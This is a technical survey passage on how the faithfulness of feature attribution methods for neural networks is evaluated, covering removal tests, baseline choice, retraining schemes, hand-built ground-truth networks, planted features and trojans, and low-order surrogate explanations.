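Suppose a model computes OR(x1, x2) + 0.1·x3, where each feature is 1 when present and 0 when masked. With all three features present, the output is 1.1. Masking only x1 or only x2 changes nothing, because the other keeps the OR at 1. Masking only x3 lowers the output by 0.1, so a test that masks one feature at a time gives the best result to an explanation that ranks x3, the least important feature, first. Keeping one feature at a time gives outputs of 1, 1 and 0.1, which are a much better guide to importance.

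Deletion handles this case correctly because it keeps earlier features masked as it removes more. Removing x1, x2 and then x3 gives outputs of 1.1, 0.1 and 0, a total of 1.2. Starting with x3 gives 1, 1 and 0, a worse total of 2. If deletion stopped after one feature, before masking the second member of the pair, it would give the same wrong result as the single-feature tests.

Shanklin and colleagues compare eight tests by writing each in the same form. They specify which altered inputs a test uses, what counts as a good response from the model, and how the test combines the responses. They sort the eight into three groups according to what each takes an explanation to claim:

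- Infidelity and faithfulness correlation take the scores to predict changes in the output.
- Comprehensiveness, AOPC and a test that adds random noise to the top features take the output to depend on the features named.
- Sufficiency, insertion and a test that adds noise to all the other features take the named features to be enough.

Their proof that tests can conflict uses a function of four features whose output on the full input is 20. Masking one feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1. They then compare three explanations, each of which ranks two features at the top:

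| Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each test ranks a different explanation highest, and any two of the tests rank at least one pair of explanations in opposite orders. The function is fairly ordinary, since restoring a feature never lowers its output. The proof shows that these conflicts can occur, but not how often they do in trained networks.

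*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on how often these tests agree. It applied 13 attribution methods to four models that process documents such as forms and receipts, using eight datasets, and compared how the tests ranked the methods. AOPC, sufficiency, faithfulness correlation and the single-feature test agreed strongly. Sensitivity-n, which, like faithfulness correlation, compares sums of scores with the effects of masking groups of features, had rank correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 with those four. Infidelity agreed with none of the other tests. It gave almost all the methods nearly identical values, so it could hardly have ranked them, but the study used a version that adds noise to the input instead of masking features.

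These rankings come from scores averaged over each dataset, so tests that agree strongly on average can still conflict often on individual inputs. Tests that share a baseline may also agree because they share its faults. In this study, every test that needed a baseline used the same one as the attribution methods. Occlusion, which ranked among the best methods for faithfulness, scores features with the same masking operation the tests use. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) similarly argues that, for language models, a method that scores features by zeroing them should in theory set the upper limit on deletion and insertion tests that track the output probability. The paper instead counts how often the model's answer flips as tokens are removed 5% at a time.

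Shanklin and colleagues recommend choosing a test based on how people will use the explanation, and stating the reasons for the choice. In their example, a loan applicant's short credit history and high use of available credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value gives the first two factors 2 each, so a notice with room for two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use incorrectly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

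This does not always favour the single-feature test, because a penalty that applies if either of two factors is bad works like the OR function. When both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the test would credit it to neither. The researchers conclude that the purpose of a notice narrows the choice without settling it. That seems right, so a claim that one method is "more faithful" than another is incomplete unless it names the test.

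### Inputs unlike the training data

The main objection to all of these tests except Selbæk and Hammer's is that they run the network on inputs unlike its training data (out-of-distribution inputs), which is the masking problem from section 1. If blacking out half of a photograph lowers the probability of "dog", the drop could reflect lost evidence or an erratic response to black patches, and the test does not show which. One remedy is to fine-tune the network on masked inputs (section 6).

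The choice of baseline determines how strange the masked inputs are and can change which method scores best. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) tested more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, using over 2,000 photographs and 11 baselines. The baselines added random noise, replaced pixels with a single value such as zero or the mean, used local averages, shuffled nearby pixels, or preserved part of the image's frequency content. The methods' deletion ranking changed greatly between baselines. It was equally unstable for a vision transformer, a newer type of image classifier, which they tested on 6,000 explanations with nine baselines.

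The insertion ranking was much steadier on ResNet50, but the researchers argue that this is misleading. At each step, they measured the distance from the partly masked image to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images that were clearly out-of-distribution, whereas most of the deletion score came from more normal images. Insertion starts from a completely masked image, so it favours methods that make the image familiar to the network in the fewest steps. Its rankings may therefore be stable because they measure this same irrelevant ability with every baseline.

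Even for a linear model, the ranking that scores best on a deletion test can depend on how features are removed. Suppose f = 3·x1 + x2, with x1 = 1 and x2 = 5. If removing a feature means setting it to zero, removing x2 first gives outputs of 3 and then 0, while removing x1 first gives 5 and then 0. The output falls faster when x2 goes first, so ranking x2 first scores better. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives this ranking, with scores of 3 for x1 and 5 for x2. If removing a feature instead means adding random noise that lowers it by 0.5 on average, the output falls by an average of 1.5 for x1 and 0.5 for x2. Ranking x1 first now scores better, and the plain gradient gives this ranking, with scores of 3 for x1 and 1 for x2.

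Picard and colleagues prove the general result for a zero baseline. The best methods in that case are gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE, which scores a pixel by the average output over random masks that keep it. For added noise, they say the best are gradient saliency and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Their proof for this case uses noise between 0 and 1 and has a sign error. Such noise raises the features on average, so ranking them in the reverse of the gradient's order gives the lowest deletion score. The main conclusion still holds, because the best ranking depends only on the weights with noise, but also on the feature values with a zero baseline.

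A good baseline should remove information without pushing the input out of distribution. In one study, the standard baselines that removed more information also pushed the images further out of distribution. With most of them, the network still confidently predicted a class after the whole image had been replaced.

This complicates how Saifullah and colleagues pick baselines. They replace random parts of the input with each candidate and choose the one that reduces the model's accuracy least, on the assumption that any extra loss comes from strange inputs. This led them to the mask token for text and the mean for images. But a baseline that leaves much of the information in place would also reduce accuracy only a little, so the procedure may select one that fails to remove features.

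Replacing the removed features with realistic content from a generative model can also make a correct explanation look unfaithful. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If the explanation correctly highlights the snow, the generative model will replace it with more snow, and the output will barely change.

They propose instead to construct an image that makes the activations in the network's second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible, and to use its pixels as the baseline. This baseline balanced the two goals better than the standard ones did. The comparison partly favours it by design, because the search targets the network's internal representation, which is also where they measure strangeness. The image also differs between networks, which makes results harder to compare across them.

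### Retraining after removal

If masked inputs are a problem because the network has never seen them, an obvious reply is to train a network on them. Hooker, Erhan, Kindermans and Kim proposed this in 2019 under the name ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It works as follows:

1. Train a network on the original data.
2. Compute an attribution for every input in the training, validation and test sets.
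3. Replace a fixed share of the highest-scoring features in each input with an uninformative value.
4. Train a new network from scratch on the modified training data.
5. Measure its accuracy on the modified test data.

Researchers repeat this with several fractions of the features removed, and again with features chosen at random. A good attribution method should remove the useful features first, so the new network should be much less accurate than one trained after random removal. Because the new network has seen masked inputs in training, a fall in accuracy can no longer be due to the inputs being unfamiliar.

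ROAR gave a startling result. Many popular attribution methods did no better than random removal.

One objection to ROAR is that the retrained network can read information from the pattern of removal itself. Suppose, as an artificial example, that a classifier recognises cats by their ears and dogs by their tails, and that an attribution method correctly highlights both. After removal, every cat photograph has a blank patch near the top and every dog photograph has one at the side. A new network can learn to tell them apart by the position of the patch, so its accuracy stays high and ROAR gives the correct method a poor score. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the shape of the removed region can leak information even in ordinary insertion and deletion tests, and therefore adds a test called ROAD, which fills in the removed pixels with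 estimated values. Retraining makes the leak worse because the network can learn which patterns go with which class.

ROAR also evaluates a different network from the one the attribution explains. Suppose that x2 is an exact copy of x1 and that the original network uses only x1. A faithful attribution gives all the credit to x1, and ROAR removes it. The retrained network then uses x2 and loses no accuracy, so ROAR again gives a poor score to a correct explanation. ROAR measures whether the attribution identifies all the information in the data that could be used to predict the label, which a faithful attribution need not do.

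### Features with negative scores

In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (AAAI 2026), Cai, Ardoin and colleagues argue that much of the poor performance of attribution methods under ROAR comes from a flaw they call the "sign issue". ROAR removes features in order from highest to lowest score, so it removes those with negative scores last. A negative score means that a feature counts against the class in question, but the feature can still help a model recognise that class.

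A feature can raise a class's raw score and still get a negative attribution, because most classifiers convert raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose a network is choosing between two birds, a kite and an eagle, which are equally likely without the beak. The beak adds 0.5 to the raw score for "kite" and 1.5 to the raw score for "eagle". The probability of "kite" falls from 0.50 to 0.27, so the beak gets a negative attribution in an explanation of "kite". If ROAR removes the features with positive attributions and leaves the beak, the new network can still use it to recognise many kites. Cai and colleagues prove that, under their definitions, such a feature becomes more informative about the class after the removal.

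Their simplest fix is to remove features in order of the absolute size of their scores. In their example photograph of a kite, removing 90% of the features this way gave accuracy 6% below random removal, as one would expect if the attribution had found the relevant features. Redundant features are still a problem, so they prefer a reversed test called "keep and retrain", which removes the lowest-scoring features first, trains on the rest, and treats high accuracy as good. The highlighted features only need to be useful, so unused copies elsewhere in the input no longer count against the explanation.

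They also replace full retraining with briefly fine-tuning the original network. KAFT-C, the version that takes the least compute, changes only the final layer, so the result stays closer to the network being explained. With 10% of the data and 10% of the training passes, KAFT-C is 100 times faster than full retraining.

In tests on three small image datasets with 90% of the features removed, all three attribution methods did worse than random under ROAR. Integrated Gradients ranked first on one dataset and last on another, but it always ranked first under each version of the reversed test.

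The researchers then combined KAFT-C with a version that removes features by absolute size. They measured the area between the two accuracy curves, so a larger number means that the method separates useful features from useless ones more clearly:

| Data and network | Gradient saliency | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (handwritten digits), small network | 26.01 | 39.48 | 72.48 |
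| CIFAR10 (small photographs), WideResNet | −1.44 | 5.24 | 20.03 |
| STL10 (larger photographs), EfficientNet | −0.41 | 0.92 | 21.67 |
| ImageNet (photographs), ResNet50 | 2.84 | 9.58 | 21.50 |
| ImageNet (photographs), Swin Transformer | −5.02 | 14.43 | 3.31 |

Integrated Gradients does little better than random on the last network. The researchers suggest that opposing effects may cancel along its path from the baseline to the input. For (x1 − x2)² at the point (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives both features an attribution of 0, although changing either one alone would change the output. On inputs of 0 and 1, this function is the XOR from section 2, whose Shapley values are also 0. Adding noise along the path raised Integrated Gradients' score on the last network from 3.31 to 30.05.

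The sign issue is a real flaw in ROAR, and the consistent rankings suggest that the reversed test is less erratic. The evidence that the reversed test is also more accurate is weaker. Cai and colleagues treat the success of Integrated Gradients as confirmation because theory led them to expect it, but their test uses that method's baseline as the replacement value, which may improve its score.

In the reversed test, a network can still use the pattern of removal, and here this leak improves the explanation's score. A method that highlights an object's outline would leave the outline visible, and a retrained network could recognise the object from its shape. Guided backpropagation produces such outlines even when the network's weights are random, as section 1 described, so it might score well without being faithful. Changing only the final layer should limit this, but the researchers tested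 only six other gradient methods, so their results don't show by how much.

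## Testing faithfulness against a known answer

Removal tests evaluate an attribution using the network's output on masked inputs, so any effect masking has on the output also affects the result. Researchers can avoid this by setting up a test where they know in advance which features the network uses, then checking whether the attribution identifies them.

A faithful attribution has to find the features that influence the model's prediction, which *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) separates from the features that determine the correct label. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) show in *AttributionLab* that the two can differ. They trained a network to tell apart two images, each with one object in the centre and another near the edge. The network classified both images correctly, even when it saw only the edge objects, but did no better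 than guessing when it saw only the central ones. A test that assumed the network used both objects would have penalised an attribution for correctly leaving out the central one. The experiment used only two images, so it shows that this can happen, not that it is common.

Researchers can close the gap by controlling the network as well as the data, but more control makes the network less like an ordinary one.

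### A network with hand-set weights

Zhang and colleagues went furthest and built a network without training it. It counts the pixels of several colours in an image and names the most common colour. Its basic operation is ReLU(z), which returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. For whole numbers x, the function

I_{>i}(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise, so

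I_N(x) = ReLU(I_{>N−1}(x) − I_{>N}(x))

is 1 only if x equals N. A pixel consists of a red, a green and a blue value. The network adds three such detectors, one for each value, and subtracts 2, which leaves 1 only if all three match the colour it is looking for. Later layers count the matches and convert the counts into probabilities that add up to 1. Pixels of the named colour therefore raise its probability, pixels of rival colours lower it, and background pixels do nothing.

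A method passed if it scored at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines how much of the attribution falls on pixels that matter and how strongly it marks them. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values, found the right pixels but often got the sign wrong, giving positive and negative scores to neighbouring pixels of the same colour. LIME first divides the image into segments, and whether it passed depended on the program that drew them. Integrated Gradients passed when its baseline was the true background colour and failed when it was black, a common default.

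If developers say a method works for any image network, one clear failure refutes that claim, but a pass is much weaker evidence for it. For example, Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's result by the difference between the pixel and its baseline. If the baseline is the background colour, every background pixel scores exactly 0 whatever the network does, so the method cannot wrongly credit the background. Nobody knows the equivalent baseline for a photograph, so passing such a test doesn't show that the method would work on photographs.

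The researchers also used the hand-built network to get a true ranking of the attribution methods, against which they checked removal tests. The insertion test's ranking had a correlation of 0.42 with the true ranking, but this fell to 0.02 when they made the network react erratically to unfamiliar colours.

### Regions that cannot reach the output

*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele) tests attributions on trained networks with some connections cut. An earlier test placed four photographs in a 2 × 2 grid and checked whether the attribution for one class fell on the right photograph. But if the grid contains two breeds of dog, the network may really use features of one dog as evidence for the other. In the paper's version, DiFull, the network processes each photograph separately and has a separate classifier for each. A pixel in one photograph then cannot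 affect the output for another, so any attribution it receives for that output is wrong.

In one test, the top left and bottom right corners contained the same class, and each method had to explain the top left. Grad-CAM and most of its relatives highlighted both corners. Grad-CAM adds up the activation maps of a late layer, giving each map a single weight. If one map responds to dogs' ears and gets a positive weight because of the first dog, the second dog's ears are highlighted as well.

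RISE also did poorly. It scores a pixel by averaging the output over the masks that keep that pixel, so a pixel with no effect gets the average output over all masks when it should get 0.

Gradient methods were nearly perfect on DiFull, as was occlusion on the input image. This was certain for gradients, because the derivative with respect to a disconnected pixel is 0 in any network. Guided backpropagation also passed, although its maps barely change when the network's upper layers are random. Passing DiFull shows that a method does not credit regions that cannot affect the output, but not that its scores within the correct photograph are right. The same gradient methods did badly on the original grid, where their positive scores fell almost as often outside the correct photograph as inside it. Some of the credit outside it may have been faithful, since all four photographs in that grid could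 affect the output.

Rao and colleagues obtained very similar results with a less artificial version that cut fewer connections.

### Planting the only useful feature

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained ordinary networks on data in which only a planted feature could predict the label. They took photographs of two bird species and randomly relabeled each one, so that the species no longer predicted the label. They then altered part of every photograph with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark or blurring a region. A network that ignores the alteration would be right half of the time on average, so one that is right 95% of the time must be using it. If each original label is instead kept with probability r and flipped otherwise, the expected accuracy of a network that ignores the alteration is at most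 the larger of r and 1 − r.

The correct region has to include every place where an alteration could appear. If positive photographs have a watermark at the top and negative ones have one at the bottom, a network can recognise a negative photograph by the lack of a watermark at the top.

Of 100 networks, 70 were more than 95% accurate. In these 70 networks, none of the five attribution methods consistently put nearly all its credit on the planted region. SHAP did best, putting 69% of its credit on regions that covered 40% of the image on average, compared with 40% for a random map. The methods often found a watermark more easily when it was present than when its absence was the evidence.

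A low percentage here is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than a failure on the hand-built network. A network can respond to the bird strongly enough to change its score but not its answer, and a faithful attribution would reflect that response. Small attribution scores on many unaltered pixels can also add up to a large share of the total.

The same team tested attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to a text network's summary of a sentence. They changed every article to "the" in one class of beer reviews and to "a" in the other, with the labels again assigned at random. The network was right more than 97% of the time, but the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, got only 8.6% of the attention. One possible reason is that this network mixes information between words before it applies attention, so the weight on "brewer" may reflect the "the" before it.

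Other researchers plant features without guaranteeing that the network uses all of them. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from *Where's Waldo?* and counts the whole shape as the correct answer, although a network might recognise a square by one corner. Sarpong and Commey describe a safer procedure for text classifiers, in which researchers insert known shortcut words and confirm that the trained model relies on them before testing the attributions.

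### Planted bugs and random weights

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked whether attributions could reveal specific errors in a model. In one experiment, every bird in the training data appeared against the sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. Given only a background, the trained network predicted the matching animal 97% of the time, so it had learned to use the background.

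The researchers compared the attributions with a mask that covered only the background, on a scale where 1 means identical. Most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.1. All of them scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against a second mask, but these scores are weak evidence of faithfulness because the researchers had weighted that mask using each method's own attribution for the empty background. Zhou and colleagues add that a network trained on the same data also did well on the animals alone, so crediting only the background may not have been correct.

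In another experiment, the researchers flipped 10% of the training labels. A mislabelled photograph's attribution looked much the same as when the network had learned the correct label, with similarities of 0.73 to 0.99. The methods are therefore unpromising for finding bad labels, but they may still have been faithful, since a network can rely on the same beak whether it has learned to label the animal a bird or a dog.

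The clearest result came from replacing trained weights with random ones, starting at the output. Guided backpropagation fails this test, as Section 1 described. Adebayo and colleagues found that other methods that alter the backward pass also fail, including Deconvolution, PatternNet and some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes shares of the output back through the network. The maps from these methods barely changed when the upper layers became random.

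These methods keep mainly positive contributions as they work back through the network, and repeatedly multiplying by matrices of positive numbers makes different starting patterns nearly the same. Suppose that each of four layers multiplies a pair of numbers by the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Starting from (1, 0), which might stand for one class, gives (41, 40), and starting from (0, 1), for another class, gives (40, 41). If the rows are instead (1, −1) and (1, 1), which include a negative entry, the results are (−4, 0) and (0, −4), and the classes remain distinct. Failing this test is serious because the upper layers largely determine which class the network chooses. Passing it shows only that the weights affect the map, since a method that shuffled the correct scores in a fixed way would also pass.

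The team also asked 54 people to judge whether dog-breed classifiers were ready for sale, using the models' predictions and attributions. The participants relied mainly on the predictions, and some still recommended the model that used the background. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) found that explanations often confirmed shortcuts people already suspected but were poor at revealing unexpected ones.

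### Trojans

A trojan is a hidden rule planted in a network, such as "if a smiley face appears, answer 'bullfrog'". Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted such rules by adding small patches to 1 in every 3,000 training images and changing those images' labels. When the smiley face was added to new images, the network answered "bullfrog" for 95.8% of them. They then applied 16 attribution methods to images with these patches and checked whether the maps highlighted the patch.

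Every method except occlusion did worse than a blank map almost every time, as measured by the average distance between the map and the true outline of the patch. This is a harsh measure. A patch of 64 × 64 pixels covers about 8% of a 224 × 224 image, so a blank map is off by 0.08 on average. A map that gave 0.6 to the patch and 0.1 to everything else would be off by 0.12, although it picks out the patch perfectly. A map that highlighted one pixel of the patch and nothing else would score better than the blank one.

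The paper instead uses correlation, which would give the first of these maps a perfect score. It also compares the methods with an edge detector that uses no network. Occlusion was again the only method that consistently did better than the edge detector. Five others, including gradient saliency, LIME and a sampled version of the Shapley value, did modestly better on average. The failures are therefore not entirely due to the harsh measure.

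Occlusion suits this task because covering the patch removes the whole cause of the wrong answer. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion is known to work poorly for very small or very large features and for sets of features. In the OR example in section 3, masking either feature alone does not change the output.

### Watermarks and what draws credit

An attribution can highlight a planted feature for reasons unrelated to the planting. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Feature salience* by training networks to distinguish cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about the animal. In the third, no training image had a watermark.

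The first group of networks used the watermark. Their score for separating cats from dogs, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being informative. The second group scored 0.89 with or without an informative watermark. Faithful attributions should therefore have given the watermark much more credit in the first group.

The watermark's pixels received about twice the average pixel's credit in all three groups of networks, including those trained without watermarks. Across five attribution methods, whether the test image contained a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the credit given to the watermark's area, while whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained at most 3%. An edge filter that used no network showed a similar pattern.

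The researchers also reversed the colour encoding, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black, and retrained the networks. The images looked the same and the networks did equally well. But two methods now gave the watermark's area less credit in images with the watermark than in the same images without it, and Integrated Gradients did so in two of the three conditions. For Integrated Gradients, this is the baseline problem from section 1. With a baseline of 0, bright pixels are far from the baseline under one encoding and close to it under the other.

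The study shows that these attributions hardly track whether a feature was informative. Highlighting a watermark can still be faithful, since a network may react to it because it is unfamiliar, or use it to correct for how it changes the animal underneath. But the attributions differ only weakly between the first two groups, which is hard to reconcile with the groups' different behaviour. A highlighted watermark is therefore poor evidence of a shortcut by itself. There is better evidence that the tag on the horse photographs in section 1 was a shortcut, because Lapuschkin and colleagues removed it and pasted it elsewhere, and the classifier's answers changed.

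### Steering internal features

Researchers also use attributions to score a network's internal features, patterns of activity in its hidden layers. These features have no planted answer, but researchers can change one directly and measure the effect. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, did this in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once.

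One study trained a linear classifier to predict from a language model's features whether a film review was positive, and used SHAP to score each feature's contribution. It then steered the language model by increasing one feature at a time and measured how much the model's preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful" changed. Across 116 features, the size of the SHAP score had a correlation of 0.256 with the size of the effect. The correlation between the signed scores and the signed effects was −0.054, indistinguishable from zero. The classifier's weights had a much higher correlation with the signed effects, at 0.410.

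Averaging the scores probably accounts for much of the failure on direction. For a linear classifier, a feature's SHAP score on one sentence is its weight times the difference between its activation and its average activation in a background sample. The researchers averaged these scores over 2,000 sentences from the same dataset as the background, so the average difference is close to zero and its sign is largely a matter of chance. Signed scores for individual sentences did somewhat better, with a correlation of about 0.14 with the effects. In addition, SHAP explained the classifier but the researchers measured effects on the language model, so a perfectly faithful explanation of the classifier could still have scored badly.

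The researchers then made known edits to sentences. When they added a positive or negative clause, SHAP ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one 79% of the time. When they deleted the word that carried the sentiment, it did so 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. Zhou and colleagues' methods had similar trouble with missing watermarks.

With a more complex classifier, SHAP and two gradient methods agreed fairly well with each other (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) but matched the measured effects much less closely. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them is right.

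### Interaction methods and formal languages

Methods that score pairs of features need to be tested on tasks where researchers know which pairs matter. In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) trained small networks to recognise strings that follow a fixed rule. In the simplest language, a string is valid if its first two symbols are the same, so "aabcb" is valid and "cabcb" is not. A network that is always right has to compare the first two symbols, so their interaction should be the strongest.

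The table shows where each method ranked this pair, from 0 for the weakest interaction to 1 for the strongest. A random ranking scores about 0.5.

| Method | Baseline of zero | Baseline from valid strings | Baseline from invalid strings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Archipelago | 0.30 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

Integrated Hessians applies Integrated Gradients twice to score pairs of features. Archipelago measures how much a group of features raises the output above the baseline output. If the baseline is itself a valid string, the output is already at its highest, so the correct pair cannot raise it, which probably explains the score of 0.24. The Shapley interaction index works in this case. If the string starts with "aa" and the baseline with "cc", the output is 1 with both original symbols, 0 with only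 one of them, and 1 with neither, so the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. A baseline of zero is not a symbol in the language, and training does not determine how the network responds to it.

The second language consists of nested brackets of two types, such as "[()]", and the correct pairs are the matching brackets. The Shapley interaction index scored perfectly when the baseline replaced each bracket with the other type, but only 0.56 with a baseline of zero. Perfect accuracy guarantees less about what the network learned in this language, because the researchers made invalid strings by changing one bracket. This always leaves unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets of some type, so a network could detect every invalid string by counting. The index's perfect score suggests that the network did learn to match brackets, since counting would not single out the correct partner.

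### From designed cases to ordinary networks

One objection to these tests is that a colour counter or a network for brackets may have little in common with a network trained on photographs or ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their network does not fully resemble a trained one, and *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), which used the same kind of trojans, notes that many real bugs are not like trojans. The usual reply is that although success on such easy cases proves little, we have little reason to trust a method on complicated, unknown features if it cannot find simple, known ones.

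I find the reply convincing for DiFull and the random-weight test, which rely on facts that hold for any network.

The evidence from this kind of test is weaker for the colour counter, because a designed network can be harder to explain than a trained one. Each of the counter's colour detectors responds to one value out of 256 and drops to zero at the next, so the derivative there is of little use. A trained network may have no such spikes, so a gradient method that failed on the colour counter might still do well on photographs.

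Jumelet and Zuidema found direct evidence that results may not transfer. They trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to judge whether sentences were grammatical, then applied their methods to it and checked whether the strongest interactions linked grammatically connected words. A baseline of zero, which had done poorly on both formal languages, gave some of the best results, with 0.75 for the Shapley interaction index. They call this the attribution generalisation problem. However, this test has no known answer to check against, since RoBERTa may not rely on these grammatical links.

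Zhou and colleagues propose that developers test an attribution method before using it to explain their model. They would train a similar model on their own data, with a planted feature that it has to use, and check that the method finds the feature. The test model would resemble the one being explained because the two share an architecture and most of their data, but a method that finds a planted watermark could still miss a subtler feature.

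## Explanations built from low-order effects

One way to score well on random-mask R² is to fit the explanation directly to the network's outputs on masked inputs. A low-order explanation does this with a constant, a score for each feature and, in more complex methods, scores for small groups of features. It can be accurate only if groups larger than those it scores contribute little to the output.

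### Additive surrogates

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, one of the surrogate methods from section 1. A common version draws random masks M and chooses the surrogate g, with a coefficient w_i for each feature i, to minimize

Σ π(M) · (v(M) − g(M))² + λ · Σ |w_i|.

The weight π(M) is larger for masks that hide fewer features, so the fit concentrates on inputs close to the original. The last term makes the regression a LASSO, which penalizes large coefficients and sets many of them to exactly 0. The explanation of a long text therefore includes only some of its words.

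The weights on the masks affect the scores. In the running example, f = x1 + 2·x2·x3, with no penalty, weighting only the full input and the three masks that hide one feature gives the fit −2 + x1 + 2·x2 + 2·x3. Weighting all eight masks equally gives the fit from section 1, −0.5 + x1 + x2 + x3.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, derived the weights that KernelSHAP uses, with no penalty, to return Shapley values. A mask that keeps k of d features gets the weight

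π = (d − 1) / (C(d,k) · k · (d − k)),

where C(d,k) is the number of masks that keep k features. The formula divides by zero for the full input and the fully masked one, which means that the fit has to match the output exactly on both. This is what makes Shapley values efficient. KernelSHAP estimates the regression from a sample of masks. Every masked input helps to estimate all the scores at once, so it needs fewer network calls than estimating each score separately.

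*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) treats LIME and KernelSHAP as two settings of the same procedure that differ in how they draw and weight masks.

KernelSHAP must match two masks exactly. With three features, it gives the other six equal weight, and the result is x1 + x2 + x3. With more features, the weights become very uneven. For a 20-word sentence, 74% of masks keep between 8 and 12 words, but these masks get only 14% of the weight outside the two exact matches. Random-mask R² weights every mask equally, so even exact Shapley values can do badly on it.

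The table compares four surrogates for the running example over all eight masks:

| Surrogate | Errors | Prediction for the full input | R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 + x1 + 2·x2 + 2·x3 | 2 on two masks | 3 | 0 |
| x1 + x2 + x3 (Shapley values) | 1 on four masks | 3 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 + x1 + x2 + x3 (best additive fit) | 0.5 on all eight masks | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| x1 + 2·x2·x3 (with the pair) | none | 3 | 1 |

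The Shapley values and the best additive fit have the same scores and differ only in the constant, but using the best fit's constant raises R² from 0.5 to 0.75.

### Scores for groups

An additive surrogate cannot get past 0.75 here because it has no term for the pair x2 and x3. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, extend the regression to every group of up to ℓ features. They choose the scores E(T) that minimize

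Σ μ(S) · (v(S) − Σ E(T))²,

where the outer sum runs over all masks S and the inner sum over all groups T of at most ℓ features that S keeps. Equal weights μ give an explanation called Faith-Banzhaf, and the KernelSHAP weights give Faith-Shap. With ℓ = 1, Faith-Shap reduces to the Shapley value.

Other ways of scoring groups also meet the usual requirements for Shapley values. These are that the score for a sum of functions is the sum of their scores, that features with identical roles get identical scores, that a feature with no effect gets 0, and that the scores are efficient. Tsai and colleagues prove that Faith-Shap is the only method that meets all four and also comes from a regression of this kind.

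One example shows how much the choice of method can matter. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person adds 1 to the output, and each pair subtracts 0.2 because of friction, so all eleven together produce 11 − 55 × 0.2 = 0. The Shapley–Taylor index, an earlier method, gives every person and every pair a score of 0, which hides both the contributions and the friction. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191, close to the true values.

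Leaving out large groups can still distort the scores of small ones. The function x1·x2·x3 outputs 1 only if all three features are present. With ℓ = 2, Faith-Banzhaf fits a constant of 1/8, a score of −1/4 for each feature and 1/2 for each pair, for an R² of 0.86. Faith-Shap gives −1/6 to each feature and 1/2 to each pair, for an R² of 0.81. The negative scores imply that each feature lowers the output by itself, although it has no effect by itself. The pair scores are too high because they absorb the effect of the group of three, which the explanation cannot include, and the negative scores compensate for this.

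Regressions of this kind have to list every possible group. An input of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three.

### Exact on one input or accurate on all

The step from 0.5 to 0.75 in the running example is a small case of a general conflict. Zhang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations*, prove that no method can always satisfy three requirements:

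- Interpretability: the explanation belongs to a chosen class of simple functions, such as additive ones.
- Efficiency: the explanation gives the same output as the network on the input it explains.
- Consistency: the method returns the same function for every input, which here means every masked version of the original.

If a method returns a single function that matches the network on every input, it is the same function the network computes. So if the network is not in the simple class, the explanation isn't either.

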